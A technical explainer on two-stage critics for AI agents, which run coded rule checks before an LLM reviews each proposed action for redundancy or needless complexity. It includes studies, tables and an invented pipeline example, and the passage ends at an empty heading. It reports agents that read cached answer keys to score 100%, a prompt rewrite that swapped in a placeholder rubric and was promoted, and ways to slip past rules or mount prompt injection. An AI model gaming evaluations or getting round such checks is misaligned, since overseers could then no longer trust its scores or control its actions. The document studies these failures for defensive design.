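# Two-stage critics for agent workflows: rule checks followed by LLM review

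## What a two-stage critic is

A two-stage critic is a component of an AI agent that reviews each proposed action before it takes effect. In the first stage, ordinary code rejects any proposal that breaks a fixed rule. In the second, a language model judges whether each remaining proposal repeats something already done or makes the work more complicated than the task justifies. The design suits agents that run commands, query databases or change their own workflow, because a bad step can destroy data and an unnecessary one adds cost for as long as it stays in the workflow.

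### The agent loop

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a text, the prompt, and generates a continuation. The model only produces text, so an agent, a program built around it, carries out the actions specified in the model's output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent assembles a prompt from its instructions and the user's request and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the agent runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns an answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single user request.

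The loop has three steps: observe, propose and act. The proposer is the model or agent that suggests the next action. Its suggestion is a proposed action until it takes effect, and can be a tool call, a plan step or a change to the workflow.

Agents differ in how much of the plan the model controls. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), a paper on assigning customs codes, describes a range from the open-ended loop of ReAct, a method that alternates written reasoning with actions, to workflows, which run a predefined sequence of model calls. *Sherlock* (2025) treats a workflow as a graph. Each node is a subtask for an LLM call, with tools if needed, and each edge passes one node's output to the next. Some agents also edit the graph they run on, in which case adding a node is a proposed action, just as running a command is.

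Other code can run between an agent's proposal of an action and its execution. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users run their own code at this point through hooks, which are small programs that run at set moments. Anthropic's list of hook events includes one that fires before a tool call and can block it, and another that fires only after the call has succeeded. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, a hook at the earlier event can deny the call and return the reason to the model, or ask the user to decide. The critic belongs at the earlier event because a check that runs afterwards can report the loss of a table but cannot prevent it.

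### Critics that block and critics that advise

Some critics can only advise, not stop an action. *WirelessAgent++* (2026), a system that designs workflows for wireless networks, uses an entirely rule-based critic. It parses the workflow's code, checks the current score and the kinds of recent error, and recommends how bold the next change should be. Its report is added to the prompt of the model that writes the change, "guiding, but not constraining" it. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) uses an LLM agent as an advisory critic. The agent inspects the live application without changing anything, writes a critique, and adds a corrected next step if it finds fault with the work. The main agent receives the critique and any correction as a message.

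A critic can be given the power to block whether it is code or a model, and one product can use a critic to block some actions and only warn about others. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an LLM classifier that checks the hand-off when one agent delegates work to another. The classifier can deny the delegation, but when the results come back, it can only attach a warning to them.

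A two-stage critic blocks the proposals it rejects. The proposer can ignore bad advice, but after a wrong rejection it has to propose something else, so a blocking critic's errors harm the task more than an advisory critic's do.

### The procedure

The critic's inputs are the proposal, the current state of the system (which tables exist, how much money the agent has spent) and the history of earlier actions and verdicts.

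```
review(proposal, state, history):
    for rule in hard_constraints:
        if rule is broken by (proposal, state, history):
            return REJECT, rule.reason
    return llm_reviewer(proposal, state, history)
        # APPROVE, REJECT, REVISE or ESCALATE, with a reason

repeat until the task is finished:
    proposal = proposer(task, state, history)
    verdict, reason = review(proposal, state, history)
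    if verdict is ESCALATE:
        verdict, reason = ask_person(proposal, reason)
    if verdict is APPROVE:
        result = execute(proposal)
        state = observe()
        add proposal and result to history
    else:
        add proposal, verdict and reason to history
```

The loop over `hard_constraints` is the rule stage. A hard constraint is a condition that no action may break, stated precisely enough for code to test. The rule stage calls no model and gives the same verdict on the same input. Constraints written into the proposer's prompt are less reliable because, as *LLM-as-Code* (2026) points out, a model follows a rule in its prompt only with some probability. Adding rules to the prompt does not steadily improve results, because past a certain number they compete for the model's attention. Rule checks in code also take little compute. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime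 Graphs* (2026), a survey of workflow optimization, notes that software can check a workflow's format before any compute-heavy execution starts.

In the pseudocode a proposal that fails a rule never reaches the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes this order in a system that repeatedly rewrites the prompt of another agent. Four coded checks run on every rewrite:

- a cap on the number of examples it adds
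- a cap on the number of edits
- a scan for text that would direct the target agent to read files or run commands
- a test that the prompt still parses and its declared output format is unchanged

Only then does an LLM auditor see the rewrite. A rejection by the code stands even if the auditor accepts.

The call to `llm_reviewer` is the LLM stage, and the model behind it is the LLM reviewer. The reviewer handles questions that no written test covers. Published examples of reviews for redundancy or complexity are scarce. One prompt in *From Uncertainty to Action* has a model check the last few actions for useless repetition. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) prints the prompt of an LLM critic that revises workflow designs to make them more cost-effective. The prompt forbids overly expensive solutions, but it also tells the critic to respect the designer's idea and try costly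 components. The model has to decide how to balance these instructions.

Auto mode in Claude Code is a deployed system with a similar design. It applies permission rules first and then an LLM classifier. However, most of the rules are meant to let harmless actions, such as file reads, through without a model call, and the classifier checks for dangerous actions rather than redundant ones.

The critic returns each rejection to the proposer with a reason, so that the next attempt can differ. Because a proposer can keep offering variants of the same bad idea, the loop also needs a limit, which the pseudocode omits. Anthropic explains that auto mode stops the model and turns to a person after three consecutive denials or twenty in a session. Sending a proposal to a person instead of approving or rejecting it is called escalation. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a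 catalogue of ways to couple models with rules, recommends limiting the number of retries and stopping as soon as the same fault recurs. It lists the rule stage as "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose" and adds that no measurement yet isolates that stage's effect.

### Five proposals for a data pipeline

An invented example shows how the two stages divide the work. An agent maintains a data pipeline for an online shop. Every night the pipeline loads new orders, removes duplicates and updates a model that forecasts late deliveries. The agent proposes five actions.

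| | Proposed action | Relevant facts | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete the production table `orders` | No agent may delete a production table | Rule stage rejects |
| 2 | Run a query with an estimated cost of $120 | The limit is $50 per query | Rule stage rejects |
| 3 | Add a step `unique_orders` that removes repeated orders | The existing step `clean_ids` already does this | LLM stage rejects as redundant |
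| 4 | Replace the forecasting model with an ensemble of three models | Accuracy rises from 91.2% to 91.3%, and computing cost triples | LLM stage rejects as unjustified complexity |
| 5 | Add a step that checks delivery dates before loading | A supplier has begun to send blank dates, and no other step catches them | Both stages approve |

For actions 1 and 2, the code compares a table name with a list and a number with a limit, which requires no judgment about the pipeline.

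Action 3 is redundant because its effect has already been achieved or another part of the workflow provides it. The two deduplication steps share no name or code, so a search for `unique_orders` finds nothing, and someone has to recognize that the steps do the same thing.

Action 4 breaks no rule. Unjustified complexity means added steps, components or cost for which nobody has shown a sufficient expected benefit, and how much is sufficient depends on the task. A tenth of a point of accuracy might be worth a great deal to a bank that screens millions of payments, but very little to a shop that wants to warn customers about late parcels. If the shop set a threshold, such as a gain of at least half a point of accuracy for any doubling of cost, the rule stage would catch Action 4.

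Action 5 is the difficult case because it superficially resembles action 3. Both add a step to a pipeline that already has several, so a reviewer told to look for surplus steps may well reject action 5.

### Origins in the LLM-Modulo framework

The division between coded checks and model judgement follows a proposal by Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They argued that LLMs can't plan reliably or check plans, but are good at generating candidate plans. In their framework, an LLM generates a plan, a set of external critics checks it, and a controller combines their criticisms into the next prompt.

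Hard critics test a plan's correctness, including the causal order of its steps, timing, resources and unit tests. Soft critics judge its style, its fit with the user's preferences and whether people would find it understandable. The framework allows an LLM to serve as a soft critic. A plan is valid once it passes all the hard critics. They alone make the framework sound, meaning that it never outputs an incorrect plan, and this guarantee holds only relative to their model of the world. The framework doesn't guarantee that it will find a plan, since that depends on the LLM eventually generating a good one.

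A two-stage critic differs from the 2024 LLM-Modulo framework in two ways. It reviews actions one at a time while the agent is working, whereas LLM-Modulo examines a whole plan before execution. It also lets the LLM reviewer veto an action, whereas LLM-Modulo requires only the hard critics' approval. The LLM stage therefore has more power than LLM-Modulo required, but it lacks the hard critics' guarantee.

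The best-known early tests used TravelPlanner, a benchmark of travel requests such as three days in Myrtle Beach for one person from Washington on $1,400. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) tested 180 requests with up to ten rounds of criticism each. The share of itineraries that met every constraint rose from 4.4% to 20.6% with GPT-4-Turbo, and from 0% to 5% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Later that year, *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reported a rise from 8.3% to 23.9% with GPT-4o and from 4.4% to 25% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second paper also varied the feedback in a calendar-scheduling task with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Scores were consistently lower when the model was told only that its proposed time did not work than when it was given a full list of faults. Naming only the first fault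 worked about as well as the full list, which suggests that a rejection should include at least one specific reason.

These gains came from coded checks and repeated attempts. The critics, including those labelled "style" critics in the first study, came from the benchmark's own constraints, so the model was in effect retrying against the criteria used to score it. Neither study tested an LLM as a soft critic or examined redundant or needlessly complicated actions.

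The scores are now out of date. *TriFlow* (2025), a travel planner that also checks and repairs its drafts, passed 91.1% of the 180 validation requests with GPT-4o. The premise that LLMs cannot plan is out of date too. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 formal planning tasks, while the best conventional planner solved 234. They still checked every plan with VAL, a coded validator that Kambhampati and colleagues had named as a possible hard critic, and discarded the plans that failed.

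### False rejections and misses

A coded rule gives wrong results when its author wrote it badly or when it works from wrong data. An LLM reviewer can be wrong about any proposal, and LLMs have a poor record of checking plans. Either stage can accept a bad proposal or reject a good one.

| | Critic approves | Critic blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Action should go ahead | Correct approval | False rejection |
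| Action should not go ahead | Miss | Correct rejection |

The false-rejection rate is the number of good actions the critic blocks, divided by all good actions. The miss rate is the number of bad actions it passes, divided by all bad actions. Suppose the reviewer in the shop's pipeline wrongly blocks the date check and wrongly passes the second deduplication step, but judges the other three actions correctly. The miss rate is then one in four and the false-rejection rate is one in one, though a single good action is far too few to estimate a rate from. The false rejection also does more harm, because it lets blank dates into the forecasts, while the extra deduplication only wastes some computing time every night.

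Anthropic reports both rates for auto mode, calling them the false positive and false negative rates. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Both results concern dangerous actions, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would misjudge an ensemble or a duplicate step.

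People make these errors too, which matters when the critic escalates a decision to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine approval requests. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Error rates alone do not show whether a critic helps the task. To find out, you need a no-critic baseline, which is the same workflow run without the critic. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) studied LLM critics that guide an automated search for machine-learning models. These critics help decide where to search next, not whether an action is safe or redundant. The paper found that adding a critic can worsen the search, and it recommends comparing against a no-critic run at the intended budget before relying on a critic.

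## The rule stage: enforcing hard constraints without a model call

Each rule can be a small function that returns either nothing or a reason to reject. Most rules in published systems check a proposal's format, permissions, budget or preconditions, or whether it repeats an earlier action. Running the checks in that order makes sense because later ones depend on earlier ones. For instance, code cannot compare a query's cost with a limit if the proposal contains no valid query.

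### Format and schema

A schema specifies, in machine-readable form, a tool's name, the arguments it takes and the values they may have. The code compares the proposal with the schema.

```python
def check_format(proposal, state, history):
    tool = TOOLS.get(proposal.tool)
    if tool is None:
        return "no such tool"
    if tool.required - set(proposal.args):
        return "missing argument"
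    for name, value in proposal.args.items():
        if name not in tool.types:
            return "unknown argument: " + name
        if not isinstance(value, tool.types[name]):
            return "wrong type: " + name
```

The validator in *Try, Check and Retry* (2026), a method for tool calling with long prompts, tests these same things. *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for practising tool calls, also checks numeric bounds, permitted values, and the length and pattern of strings. Its error messages name the constraint the call broke. Gecko can then run an LLM check, because a value can have the right type and still make no sense.

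These checks depend on an accurate schema. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes implementation drift, in which a tool's behaviour no longer matches its declared schema. It recommends tying each schema to a tool version and revalidating the policy after every change.

### Permissions

Here the code looks up the tool and its arguments in a record of what the agent may do.

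```python
def check_permission(proposal, state, history):
    if proposal.tool == "delete_table":
        if proposal.args["table"] in state.production_tables:
            return "no agent may delete a production table"
```

While this rule lists what is forbidden, other systems list what is permitted and reject the rest. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the agent a set of capabilities for each task. Each capability names a tool and fixes the arguments that matter for authorization, such as the recipient of a payment. A monitor that uses no LLM denies a call to a permitted tool if those arguments differ from the fixed values.

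An incomplete list of forbidden actions lets some dangerous actions through (a miss), while an incomplete list of permitted actions blocks some harmless ones (a false rejection).

A false rejection does less harm if it comes with a list of what the proposer may do instead. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) describes an agent that has only some of its tools available on each turn. When the model calls any other tool, the code rejects the call and returns the list of available ones. This happened on 2.3% of turns. In 78% of those cases the model picked an available tool on the next turn, and in the rest it asked the user for clarification.

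### Budgets and size caps

For a budget rule the code needs a cost or a count, and a limit to compare it with.

```python
def check_budget(proposal, state, history):
    if proposal.tool == "run_query":
        cost = state.estimate_cost(proposal.args["query"])
        if cost > 50:
            return f"estimated cost ${cost}, limit $50 per query"
```

A limit on total spending needs more care. Suppose $50 remains and the agent sends two $30 queries at once. If the code checks both before either has run, both pass. ToolFence avoids this by checking the budget and reserving the amount in one indivisible step. It uses up the reservation once the query is confirmed to have run, and releases it if the query is confirmed not to have run.

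Size caps work in the same way. They can limit a workflow to ten steps, or limit the size of a single change, which *WirelessAgent++* caps at five lines of code. A cap is a crude way to limit complexity because it doesn't depend on what the steps achieve.

### Preconditions and ordering

Some actions are acceptable only after something else has happened. The code reads the state or the history and tests whether it has.

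```python
def check_order(proposal, state, history):
    if proposal.tool == "train_forecast":
        if "clean_ids" not in state.steps_done_tonight:
            return "remove duplicate orders before training"
```

*Tool Attention Is All You Need* uses conditions such as whether the user has logged in or confirmed a plan. These conditions depend on the system's state rather than the proposal's text, so rewording the proposal cannot bypass them. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) represents the whole plan as a graph. A call passes its check only if it belongs to a step whose predecessors have finished. The code labels a call "unknown" if its tool appears nowhere in the plan, and "out of order" if the tool belongs to a step that is not yet due. *Prefix Executability* (2026) applies the same idea to data. In its checklist,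 a step may use a value only if the prompt, the initial state or an earlier step supplies it.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured the effect of such checks on an agent that handled customer requests at a simulated airline. The agent's tools carried out any well-formed call, even ones that the airline's policy forbade. In 78% of the agent's failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. The researchers put four checks in front of the tools. One of them read the booking and blocked a cancellation if the fare rules did not allow it.

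With GPT-4o-mini, the checks raised the share of successful attempts from 29.6% to 42.0% over 50 tasks with five attempts each. A second run with fifteen new attempts per task showed almost the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that experiment was not repeated. In one task, the user lies to get a cancellation. The agent handled it correctly in all 16 attempts with the checks and in at most one of 16 without them, because the code checked the booking rather than the user's story. All of these decisions concern policy breaches, so the results are not evidence about redundant or needlessly complicated actions.

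### Exact duplicates

The last kind of check compares the proposal with earlier actions. Equality alone is too strict a test, because the same call can give a new result once something has changed. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark of faults in coding agents' working process, therefore defines a duplicate step as a highly similar call repeated without any substantive change of state. It exempts reruns that validate a result, commands whose output varies with time, and intended batch processing. A rule for exact repeats can follow the same definition:

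```python
def check_duplicate(proposal, state, history):
    if proposal.tool in RERUNS_ALLOWED:      # tests, status checks
        return None
    for past in reversed(history):
        if past.changed_state:
            return None                      # the result may differ now
        if (past.tool, past.args) == (proposal.tool, proposal.args):
            return "same call as before, and nothing has changed"
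```

Even this simple rule could catch many calls. *ToolCaching* (2026) found that over 40% of tool calls in a film-recommendation dataset were repeats. It stores each result and returns it when the call recurs, so the repeated call doesn't have to be run again or rejected.

Exact matching can also miss redundant calls and block useful ones. *MEMTRACK* (2025), a benchmark of agents working across chat, ticket and code platforms, describes agents that call `list_tickets()` and then `list_tickets(limit=100)`. The rule allows the second call because its arguments differ. In another run, an agent fetched the unread messages on its 11th call and again on its 23rd. The benchmark counted this as redundant, but in a live workplace new messages could have arrived in between. An agent's history records only its own actions, so the rule would block the second fetch unless someone had exempted it.

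### Checks on a prompt that rewrites itself

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* gives an unusually full account of rules in front of an LLM reviewer. Its system, PROCTOR, improves the prompts of agents that review contracts, legal compliance and code. The four coded checks that run before its LLM auditor reject a rewrite under these conditions:

| Check | Condition for rejection |
|---|---|
| Example cap | The rewrite adds more than one example |
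| Edit cap | It makes more than two edits to the instructions, or more than five if an earlier diagnosis called for restructuring |
| Tool-leak scan | The new text tells the agent to read files, search, run commands or call outside services |
| Parse-and-contract check | After a trial application the prompt no longer parses, or its declared output format has changed |

After a rejection, the proposing model receives the exact reason and can try again up to three times. If every retry fails, the system abandons the attempt and restores the last good prompt.

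Several incidents prompted these checks. In one, a rewrite called for a list of findings instead of the single JSON object that the scoring script needed. The agent's findings were correct, but the script crashed. The parse-and-contract check was added in direct response.

In an early prototype, a rewrite replaced an LLM judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's answers and silently filled in a default score of 3 out of 5. Human reviewers' scores happened to be closer to 3 than to the original judge's scores, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system promoted the placeholder.

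In a third incident, agents with access to files found cached answer keys and scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% without the files. PROCTOR's main remedy was to remove the file tools, and the tool-leak scan stops rewrites from adding instructions to use them. The two caps address a slower problem, where an example can copy a training case (one of the cases whose failures guide the rewrites) or many small edits can encode the training set one narrow rule at a time.

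Over roughly fifty iterations on ten test suites, PROCTOR logged 13 rejections or reversals:

| Event | Count |
|---|---|
| Reversal after the rewrite had taken effect and scores had fallen | 6 |
| Tool-leak violation | 3 |
| Example cap exceeded | 2 |
| Rubric replaced by a placeholder | 1 |
| Agent passed a test case that no honest agent can pass | 1 |

The total overstates what the four checks achieved. The six rewrites that were later reversed had passed both the code and the auditor, and one of them cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The impossible test case is a separate safeguard that works after an evaluation. The paper lists the placeholder incident among the rejections, but also reports that the system promoted that prompt and only a human audit caught it.

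Both example-cap rejections occurred because the shared instructions allowed three examples and four edits per rewrite, while the code allowed one example and two edits. The proposing model had followed its instructions, so these may have been false rejections. The three remaining rejections, all for tool leaks, were clearly correct.

Three catches in fifty iterations can still be worthwhile, since the checks only count items and search text, while an LLM audit uses around 10,000 tokens. But the paper has no baseline without a critic, so we don't know how much the checks improved the final prompts.

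### Advice from workflow structure

The advisory critic in *WirelessAgent++* addresses complexity more directly. If a workflow has five or more sequential steps, or nested conditions, the critic flags it as over-engineered and recommends simplification. It also sorts past errors into faults of format, unit and value. Its advice on the size of the next change depends on the current score and the record of failed changes:

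| State of the workflow | Recommended change |
|---|---|
| At least two failed changes and no successes | A single word or punctuation mark |
| Score of 0.65 or more | Minor wording only |
| Score from 0.50 to 0.65 | One structural change, no new branches |
| Score below 0.50 | Structural changes and new components |

A separate check blocks a change that exactly duplicates one that failed before or that contains a pattern known to lower scores.

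Without the advisory critic, accuracy on a set of telecommunications problems fell from 81.78% to 80.34%. The system treats score changes of up to two points as noise, so a drop of 1.44 points is weak evidence that the advice helps. The experiment tested how the advice affects the search, and did not test whether the workflows flagged as over-engineered were too complicated.

### Rules that a model writes

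People wrote the rules described so far. Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, had an LLM write them from observed inefficiencies. Their agent acts in simulated worlds, including the game Minecraft. After a run, a second LLM reads the whole sequence of states and actions, looks for errors and wasted steps, and proposes rules against them. The rules are in linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions on sequences of states. One of them reads:

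```
G( agent_has_wooden_pickaxe → X( not action_craft_wooden_pickaxe ) )
```

Whenever the agent has a wooden pickaxe, the rule forbids crafting another as its next action. In the formula, `G` means "at every point in the run" and `X` means "at the next step". A program converts each rule into a finite-state machine and tests every proposed action against it, so the check itself calls no model. The pickaxe rule is one of the few published rules aimed at redundancy, and it catches more than repeated calls because it tests whether the action's effect already exists.

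The LLM can propose rules that are too strict, so LogicGuard deletes any rule that the agent triggers more than a fixed number of times. If the rules together forbid every action, the system falls back on a minimal set of handwritten rules, and the LLM later revises the rules that caused the deadlock. Deletion suits rules about efficiency, where keeping a wrong rule does more harm than allowing a wasted step. It would work poorly for hard constraints, because an agent could remove a ban on deleting production tables by repeatedly trying to delete them.

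On 100 simulated household tasks from the Behavior benchmark, the completion rate rose from 47% to 72%. The researchers applied the rule-writing step to failed tasks for up to two rounds. They report no baseline with the same number of extra attempts, so some of the gain may come from retrying.

In Minecraft, the agent had to obtain a diamond. It succeeded in all five runs with LogicGuard and in four of five without it. With LogicGuard, the average number of actions fell from 45.5 to 35.8, and failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%. However, many of the Minecraft rules prescribe the next action, such as requiring an agent with logs and no planks to craft planks. Part of the improvement therefore probably comes from a learned recipe for the task, as well as from blocking wasted steps.

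### Rules over facts that a model extracts

In other cases people can state the rule, but code cannot establish the facts needed to apply it. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) deals with indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to the agent in an email or web page it reads. A sensible rule would forbid sending data to an address that came from such a message or page, but telling where an address came from can require some understanding of the text.

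ActGov turns each proposal into a record with a fixed set of fields and possible values. Code fills in what it can, such as whether the task permits the tool or whether an approval is outstanding. An LLM fills in the fields that require reading, including the source of each argument, and must choose from a fixed list of values. Policy predicates then decide from the record alone:

```
deny if action_is_outbound and argument_source == "untrusted"
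```

The policies define which actions a task allows, which are never allowed, and which require another condition to be met first. An LLM drafts the policies before deployment. The Z3 logic solver then searches for any record that satisfies them but violates a stated security requirement, and a person reviews the result.

The same record always gets the same verdict, but a proposal's verdict may vary because the LLM might fill in the record differently. ActGov therefore confines the model's errors to a few fields but does not eliminate them.

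The researchers tested it on two benchmarks of attacked agents, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. These are the results with the model DeepSeek-v4-pro, where task completion is for runs without an attack:

| Policies | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks succeeding | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| Developed on the same benchmark | 60.0% | 0.7% | 75.5% | 0% |
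| Developed on the other benchmark | 10.0% | 0% | 22.4% | 0% |

With three other models and policies from the same benchmark, attacks succeeded at most 0.4% to 0.7% of the time on AgentDyn and never on AgentDojo. Task completion on AgentDyn fell by between zero and about three points, less than with DeepSeek. In the bottom row, where the tasks were unfamiliar, the policies stopped every attack but also most of the legitimate work. All these results concern dangerous actions.

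### What rules cost

A rule stage runs without a model, so what it requires is mostly people's time. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which vets agents' tools with logical rules, points out that an LLM reviewer uses tokens at every decision, whereas a rule uses none once someone has specified it.

Someone has to turn a policy into an exact condition and connect it to the data needed to check it. For example, the rule about production tables needs a list of those tables and an owner who keeps the list up to date.

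The rules also need testing, because deterministic code can be consistently wrong. ToolGuardian recommends measuring how many rules the tests exercise, deliberately altering rules to see whether the tests fail, and using scenarios written by independent authors. Testing can also show that a rule adds little. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* includes a check that simulates which steps a call would unlock, but the check never fired on a malicious call in the paper's evaluation.

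Rules need updating as tools, tasks and policies change, and each update can break something. *VEPA* (2026) revises its rules after observed failures, and has to ensure that a new rule doesn't contradict an old one or undo decisions that were right before. In a rule stage that can only reject, two rules cannot produce conflicting decisions, because a single rejection blocks the action. They can still leave the agent with no permitted action, as happened in LogicGuard. PROCTOR had a simpler problem. Its caps didn't match because they were written in two places and nothing kept them the same.

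### Where rules fail

A rule covers only the cases its author foresaw. The permission check above stops `delete_table`, but the agent could empty the same table by sending the database command `TRUNCATE TABLE orders` through `run_query`. Similarly, PROCTOR's tool-leak scan searches for known phrasings, so it misses new ones. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that even a set of 174 pattern-matching rules missed 13.4% of the actions it should have blocked, and 52.9% in a collection from a domain the rules did not target. Adding rules may help only a little. In *AgentTrust* (2026), an extra set of handwritten rules raised accuracy on unseen cases from 48% to 56%.

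Other failures come from facts missing from the record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes an email that passes every type check even though its body contains customer data from a different task. Code can catch this only if the system tracks where the text came from. LogicGuard had a related problem with household tasks such as putting four plates into four boxes, one in each. Its records treated every plate and box as a separate item, so a single rule had to cover 24 correct arrangements, and the LLM struggled to write it.

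The designer must also decide what happens when a check cannot run. Reddy and colleagues let the call through if the check crashed, to avoid false rejections. For a rule against deleting production data, rejecting or escalating the call would be safer.

A wrong rule blocks good work every time the case arises. Reddy and colleagues compared each rejection with the correct course of action for the task. They audited five checks, the four from their main experiment and one for basic-economy fares:

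| Check | Rejections | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must meet fare rules | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Basic-economy fares | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Passenger count cannot change | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The baggage check was wrong in 40 of its 42 rejections. Removing the cancellation check lowered task success, but removing any one of the other four checks raised it. A task can still fail after a correct rejection. In one task, the agent was rejected repeatedly and never found a permitted plan.

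The researchers also tried checks in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own rules. With the checks, successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 64 attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. They attribute most of the drop to a bug that blocked corrected retries the tool would have accepted.

Better upkeep can fix a faulty baggage rule, but it does little to catch a duplicate call that is worded differently. One remedy is to compare calls by meaning instead of exact text. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) tried this on an agent that looks up information to answer questions. Average tool calls fell from 1.56 to 1.40 and tokens from 1,294 to 1,157, with no loss of answer quality. Running time rose because the comparison takes computation. The paper's count of redundant calls fell only from 0.44 to 0.43, so the method seems to have removed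 few of the calls that the paper classed as redundant.

In the shop's pipeline, the proposal to add `unique_orders` passes all five functions above. Its format is valid, the agent may add steps, the cost is low, no other step has to come first, and no earlier call matches it. The shop could add a rule that runs each new step on last night's cleaned orders and rejects it if it changes nothing. That would catch `unique_orders`, since `clean_ids` has already removed the repeats. But if the supplier sent no blank dates that night, the rule would also reject the delivery-date check, which would have nothing to change. Telling the two apart requires knowing what each step is for, which a second stage might be able to work out from the steps' code and descriptions.

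## The LLM stage: judging redundancy and unjustified complexity

The LLM reviewer needs information about an action's purpose to judge whether the action is redundant or too complex. People seldom write that purpose down in a form that code can test.

### Three kinds of redundancy

A redundant action can be a repeated call, an equivalent call or a duplicate component.

The rule stage can catch most repeated calls, which are the same or nearly the same as an earlier call, with no relevant change in between. *LAMMI-Pathology* (2026), an agent system for pathology, counts two calls as redundant if they use the same tool and the Jaccard similarity of their inputs exceeds 0.7. Jaccard similarity is the number of items two sets share, divided by the number of distinct items across both. It doesn't account for meaning. If the items are words, "list all late parcels sent to Norway in March" and the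 same request for April score 0.8, so the rule would count them as redundant even though they ask for different information.

An equivalent call looks different from an earlier one but returns information the agent already has. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* gives the example of asking which university the founder of SpaceX attended, which requires looking up the founder and then the university. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of such questions, agents took 3.47 reasoning steps on average, although two lookups are enough for many of them. In the extra steps, agents often rephrased the same sub-question or returned to related entities.

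A duplicate component is a step, tool or agent that does the same thing as an existing one, such as `unique_orders` when `clean_ids` already exists. The duplication doesn't appear in the agent's history because the new component has never run.

*CARE-PO* (2026), a method for training agents to make fewer tool calls, used an LLM judge to measure redundancy in finished runs on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools. The judge labelled a call redundant if the agent could have dropped it or merged it with a neighbouring call. Before the training, 61.0% of the agent's calls were redundant by this standard. In one run only 5 of 20 calls advanced the task, and the agent reached its call limit without answering.

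A coded test for near-duplicates flagged 1,307 of the 7,964 calls the judge labelled, about 16%. The judge considered 99.8% of those flagged calls removable. The 7,964 calls include runs after training, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but many of the calls the judge objected to were evidently not near-duplicates. The judge's agreement with the test supports its reliability only on cases that code can find without it.

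### What the reviewer has to see

| Kind | Example in the shop's pipeline | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated call | The agent counts the rows in `orders` twice | Earlier calls with their results, and any changes since |
| Equivalent call | The agent counts the rows with a query after a table summary has already given the number | Earlier results, and what the agent still needs to find out |
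| Duplicate component | The agent adds `unique_orders` | The code or description of every existing step, and the data each step receives |

A reviewer without this information will still return verdicts, and they can look credible. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It could not have detected any of them, because it read the same text for each faulty run as for the clean run.

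When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 clean runs. Mohammadi recommends reporting paired discrimination, which is the judge's flag rate on faulty runs minus its flag rate on the clean runs they came from. The measure would also work for redundant actions, which were not among the faults tested.

Unlike a critic, judges of redundancy often know how the run ended. *ET-Agent* (2026), another training method for agents that use tools, gives its judge the question, the correct answer and the complete run. The judge counts a call as redundant if its result repeats earlier content, goes unused in later reasoning or does not contribute to the final answer. A critic that reviews a call before it runs can apply only the first test. A search that finds nothing looks wasteful afterwards, but it may have been the most sensible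 next step. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) also judges finished runs, scoring an agent's efficiency by the amount of unnecessary evidence they contain. The 61.0% in *CARE-PO* is therefore probably more than a critic could rightly reject in advance.

A reviewer can, however, check whether the agent already has enough information to answer before it makes more calls. The LLM critic in *SPIN* (2026), a planner for industrial tasks, reads the question, the steps taken so far and a candidate answer. It returns a status, a short rationale and a true-or-false field called `can_answer_now`. If the field is true, the agent stops and skips all the remaining calls.

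### When repetition is right

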